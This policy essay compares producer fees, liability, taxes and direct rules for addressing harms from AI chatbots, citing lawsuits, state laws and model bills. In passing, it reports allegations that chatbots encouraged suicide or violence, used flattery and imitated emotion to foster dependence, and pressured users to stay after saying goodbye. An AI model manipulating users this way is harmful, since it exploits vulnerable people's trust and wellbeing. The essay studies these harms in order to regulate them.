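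### A body for chatbots

A single non-profit body would suit chatbots better than several competing ones. Competing bodies could attract members by accepting low estimates of how much their chatbots are used, as Germany's competing bodies did with packaging. The single body could still make clinics and other suppliers compete for its contracts.

**Producers should hold a minority of seats on the board.** On a board of nine, they could elect three members, with one of those seats reserved for small companies. The regulator could appoint two people from health services, two to represent users and families, and two independent experts in finance and measurement.

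The main objection to an independent non-profit is cost. Joltreau and Fleckinger's model suggests that producers would keep fees down, whereas a non-profit might try to expand. Producers should therefore be able to challenge the budget before the regulator approves it, and an outside auditor should publish what each service costs per patient.

The organisation needs data on products rather than conversations. Every three months, companies could report hours of use, users' age groups where known, the model version, and the number of users they referred to crisis services. Staff should not show the board any individual company's figures, because board members may work for its competitors.

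A shared body would not by itself reduce paperwork. The Alliance serves six states through one reporting cycle, but producers still had to submit up to eight reports in June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). State chatbot laws also use different definitions of the products they cover, as Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. States would need a common definition before companies could report once for all of them.

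The organisation would buy treatment from health services and pay for crisis lines and research. The regulator should hire the testers and decide each chatbot's harm rate, because an organisation that depended on its members' cooperation would be under pressure to score them leniently.

**The legislature and the regulator should set the targets.** The legislature could set broad aims, such as prompt treatment for people with severe dependence. The regulator could turn these into measurable targets, such as a maximum waiting time for treatment and a minimum score for chatbots on tests of handling emergencies. The compliance organisation would write a plan to meet the treatment targets, while each company would be responsible for its own chatbot's score.

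The regulator should grant the licence for five years and be able to revoke it earlier for false accounts, repeated failure to meet targets or refusal to hand over data. The threat of revocation is weak if closing the only body would interrupt patients' treatment. The body should therefore keep six months' costs in a separate account, which would be €15 million for a scheme that spends €30 million a year. Its contracts should also let a public administrator take over immediately.

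## Choosing between producer responsibility, liability, taxes and direct rules

A legislature can act on chatbots without a compliance organisation by taxing the industry, ordering companies to change their products, or making it easier for injured people to sue.

| Instrument | What someone must establish | Who receives the money | Speed | Effect on design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer responsibility | The cost of a service and each producer's share | The body that buys the service | Slow to set up, then continuous | Weak with a flat fee, stronger if the fee follows test results |
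| Liability | That a particular product injured a particular person | The injured person and their lawyers | Often years after the injury, though fear of a lawsuit can act sooner | Strong for severe injuries that people can prove |
| Tax | What to charge for and how much | The government | Fairly quick, because tax offices already exist | Weak unless the tax follows harmful behaviour |
| Direct rules | That a feature is harmful and avoidable | Nobody, apart from fines | Quick once in force | Strong for the features listed, weak for others |

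### One severe injury

Charbel Habib of Lebanon blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) are suing OpenAI for negligence. They must normally show that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the death.

A company can dispute each of these points. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

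Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a companion app causes ten serious injuries a year, each worth €1 million in damages, and a €2 million safeguard would prevent six of them. The company would be negligent if it omitted the safeguard, which would prevent €6 million of harm. If it installs the safeguard, it is no longer negligent under this test, so the four people still injured each year receive no damages.

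Under strict liability, the company would pay those four victims too, even if it had been careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the animal hurts. The main argument for strict liability is that a company still paying €4 million a year has a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of, or to drop a feature that does more harm than good. Victims also no longer have to prove carelessness using records the company holds.

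### Three versions of stricter liability

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would require companies to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". They could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The bill is based on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's model. It covers both general-purpose and companion chatbots, and would apply to businesses that distribute them as well as to developers. Users could recover their losses and legal costs, and violations could bring civil penalties of $5,000 each. The bill passed one Assembly committee on 19 October 2026 and was before another in mid-November.

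Another New Jersey bill, A5090, sets a higher penalty of $20,000 but is closer to a negligence standard, because it gives companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a bill for states to copy. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats the developer of a powerful AI model as the manufacturer of a product. An injured person would still have to show that the model was defective. To decide this, a court would consider how well the developer had tested the model, whether it had given adequate warnings, and whether a person could have stepped in to prevent the harm. If the developer failed to produce the relevant records, the court could assume that the records would have counted against the developer.

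The model bill also makes the companies behind a defective model jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can collect the full amount from any company that helped cause the harm. Suppose a court awards €1 million to a user of Luna, the companion app built on a rented model, and assigns 70% of the blame to Luna's owner and 30% to the model's developer. If Luna's owner is bankrupt, the developer must pay the whole €1 million. A contract that made Luna's owner cover the developer's liability would be void.

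The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological injury. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The directive does not treat information as a product, so it may not cover a chatbot that merely gives a wrong answer.

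### The lawsuits so far

American courts have not yet settled how these principles apply to chatbots. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported on 1 December that families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four new private suits that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed in October, after a dozen earlier ones. California's courts have combined many of the earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding.

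Even a successful lawsuit is of little use if the company cannot pay. In 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including one that Megan Garcia brought in 2024 over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In October it filed for bankruptcy with assets between $50 million and $100 million, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). If twenty more families had each won $10 million, the awards would have totaled $200 million, at least twice the company's assets.

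The lawsuits did not necessarily cause the bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The companion app illustrates the first objection. If only one victim in five wins compensation, its company expects to pay €2 million a year without the safeguard and €800,000 with it. The safeguard would therefore save €1.2 million but cost €2 million, so the company has no financial reason to install it.

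The other two objections apply most to developers that would have to pay for harm done by other companies' products. A developer cannot control what people do with a model it has published, so it might stop publishing models. And if it had to pay for Luna's mistakes, it might stop renting out its model and sell its own companion instead. An exception for altered models, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's bill, reduces the problem, but that exception doesn't cover routine fine-tuning or any change the developer should have foreseen.

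### Many mild cases of dependence

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, the chance that chatbots caused a particular user's illness is roughly:

probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*

Here *RR* is again users' relative risk. If it is 1.2, the probability is 17%, and every patient relying on statistics alone would lose, even though chatbots caused €30 million of harm in the earlier example. If it is 2.5, the probability is 60%, and every patient could win, including the 40% who would have become ill anyway.

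A transcript of damaging conversations could strengthen a user's case, but someone mildly dependent on a chatbot rarely loses enough to justify suing. New Jersey's bill would help a little by letting users recover their legal costs.

Organisations that bear part of the cost of widespread harm may also fail to recover it in court. A California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

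State governments can act against widespread harm more easily, because consumer protection law usually lets them sue over misleading claims without proving that each customer was injured. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had claimed its harmful products were safe. They also argue that some of its models use flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims.

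Producer responsibility suits mild dependence better than private lawsuits do. A regulator must estimate how much harm chatbots cause across the population, but it need not prove who made each patient ill. Money collected from producers can pay for treatment even if nobody sues. The scheme still needs evidence that chatbots caused some of the harm. That evidence is weak for mild dependence, so a legislature might begin with rules against the worst features.

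### Three reasons to tax AI

Unlike a producer fee, a tax does not oblige the government to provide companies with a service in return. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI. The first is to discourage harmful behaviour by making it more expensive. A company might then do less of it, find a safer alternative, or raise its prices, which would reduce demand. The second is to redistribute the industry's gains to people who bear its costs. The third is to pay for oversight. American tobacco companies, for example, already pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of their products.

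The purpose of a tax should determine what the government taxes. A redistributive tax can fall on profits, but a corrective tax needs to fall on something close to the harm that companies can still reduce. A tax of one cent an hour, like the flat fee at that rate, would give producer C too little reason to redesign its chatbot.

Faivre and Cen suggest reducing the tax for systems that do well on public tests. This would work much like fee modulation and would be just as open to gaming.

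Taxes have practical advantages. Governments already have the staff to collect and audit them. In the United States, the Senate can also pass some tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But unless the law reserves the revenue for a purpose, a government can spend it on anything. Companies may also move computing to places with lower taxes, although a tax on chatbot use within the country would be harder to avoid.

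Taxes are poorly suited to some harms. Faivre and Cen argue that putting a price on discrimination or loss of privacy may be wrong in principle, because it treats a violation of someone's rights as an ordinary business cost. Taxing false information is difficult in practice because the damage is hard to trace to particular answers or products. The objection in principle also applies to the worst chatbot behaviour. A government could tax long conversations with companion chatbots, but it should ban chatbots from encouraging suicide rather than tax it.

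### State chatbot laws

JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. It gives the same figure for bills signed in 2026 alone, so the total may be slightly higher if it includes the laws New York and California passed in 2025. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by then, though the House had approved a bill that would require crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

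California's SB 243, on which several states have modelled bills, combines direct rules with liability. It requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing the chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must disclose that it is not human and suggest a break every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

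A legislature can impose a direct rule without calculating the cost of the harm or dividing that cost among producers. To ban AI companions from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, for example, it needs good reason to think that the tactic is harmful and that companies can avoid it.

However, a uniform rule can waste money when chatbots differ. In the earlier example, C could spend €5 million a year on crisis staff and prevent €10 million of harm. Suppose the same staff would do little for the users of A and B, whose chatbots are already safer. A law that required all three companies to hire crisis staff would cost €15 million and prevent only about €10 million of harm. If the law instead set a maximum failure rate in simulated emergencies, A and B could meet it without the extra staff.

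Companies can also comply with a rule without making their products much safer, and have no reason to go beyond it. California exempted smart speakers and video games at the industry's request, and many of the advocacy groups that had supported the bill withdrew their endorsement after changes like these. JCOTS criticises vague terms in the state laws, such as "reasonable efforts", because there is no technical agency to clarify them. Attorneys general often lack the resources to enforce the laws. Virginia has no agency with the expertise to oversee an AI law, but a tax or producer fee could pay for one.

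### Falling cultural variety

Lawsuits can do almost nothing about falling cultural variety, because nobody can show that a chatbot injured them by making other people's writing more alike. A direct rule would have to specify how varied a chatbot's answers should be, and in the United States it would also face free-speech objections.

A tax is the best choice if a government wants to spend money on culture, though like any cultural levy, it would not change the chatbots. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits could be suitable when large models cause widespread harms that nobody can trace to a particular use. If developers made €5 billion of such profits, a 1% tax on them would raise €50 million for translation, publishing and film in minority languages.

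A disclosure rule might influence design slightly more, at little cost. If developers had to publish the results of a standard variety test, a publisher or school could consider them when choosing a chatbot. This would help only if the available chatbots differed, and the evidence so far suggests their answers are often similar.

### Paying twice and filling gaps

Combining producer responsibility with liability can make a company pay twice for the same loss. Suppose a fund financed by producers spends €3,000 on a patient's treatment, and the patient later wins €50,000 in court from one of those producers, including €3,000 for that treatment. The law could require the patient to repay €3,000 to the fund, leaving them with €47,000 for their other losses.

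The same problem arises if a corrective tax and a producer fee both charge companies for the same €30 million of harm. Companies would pay €60 million unless the law let them deduct the fee from the tax. A fine for breaking a safety rule does not duplicate either charge, because it is meant to punish the company rather than to pay for the damage.

Other combinations of these policies can fill gaps that one policy leaves. Producers' fees can pay to treat people who could not win a lawsuit, and liability can compensate a bereaved family for losses that treatment cannot repair. Incident reports required by a safety rule can help a regulator set the fee. Compulsory insurance, or a reserve fund financed by producers, could pay victims if a company goes bankrupt.

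Companies may ask for protection from lawsuits in return for paying a fee. The United States made a similar bargain over vaccines in 1986. The government taxes each dose 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against. The tax finances a compensation fund, and injured people must apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the law also bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design.

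Congress wanted to stop manufacturers from abandoning vaccines, which protect whole communities. That argument for immunity is much weaker for companion apps. Immunity would also remove one of companies' strongest financial reasons to prevent severe injuries, and a flat fee would not replace it.

### Whether a fee becomes permission

Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as "a moral license" to continue a harmful practice. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started to see the extra time as something they could buy.

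A company may be less susceptible to this effect, since it already weighs costs against profits and feels no guilt. A chatbot fee might also be large enough to change its decisions, unlike the small fine on parents. The greater risk is that the company will tell courts, ministers and customers that it has paid for the harm and owes nothing more. Employees who want a safer design may also find it harder to persuade the company once it can point to the payment.

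The law can reduce this risk by stating that paying the fee is no defence in court. Similarly, under the Future of Life Institute's bill, following the rules does not by itself protect a company from liability, and injured people keep any other legal claims they have. A chatbot law should also forbid companies from advertising their payments as proof of safety.

The gravest behaviour should be banned rather than subject to a fee. It should be illegal to offer a chatbot that encourages suicide, with fines well above any profit from offering it and a recall if the company fails to correct the problem. For less serious failings, the fee could rise each time a company fails the same test. For example, if C's chatbot pressured users to stay after they had said goodbye, C's fee could double after a second failed test, and the regulator could order C to remove the feature after a third.
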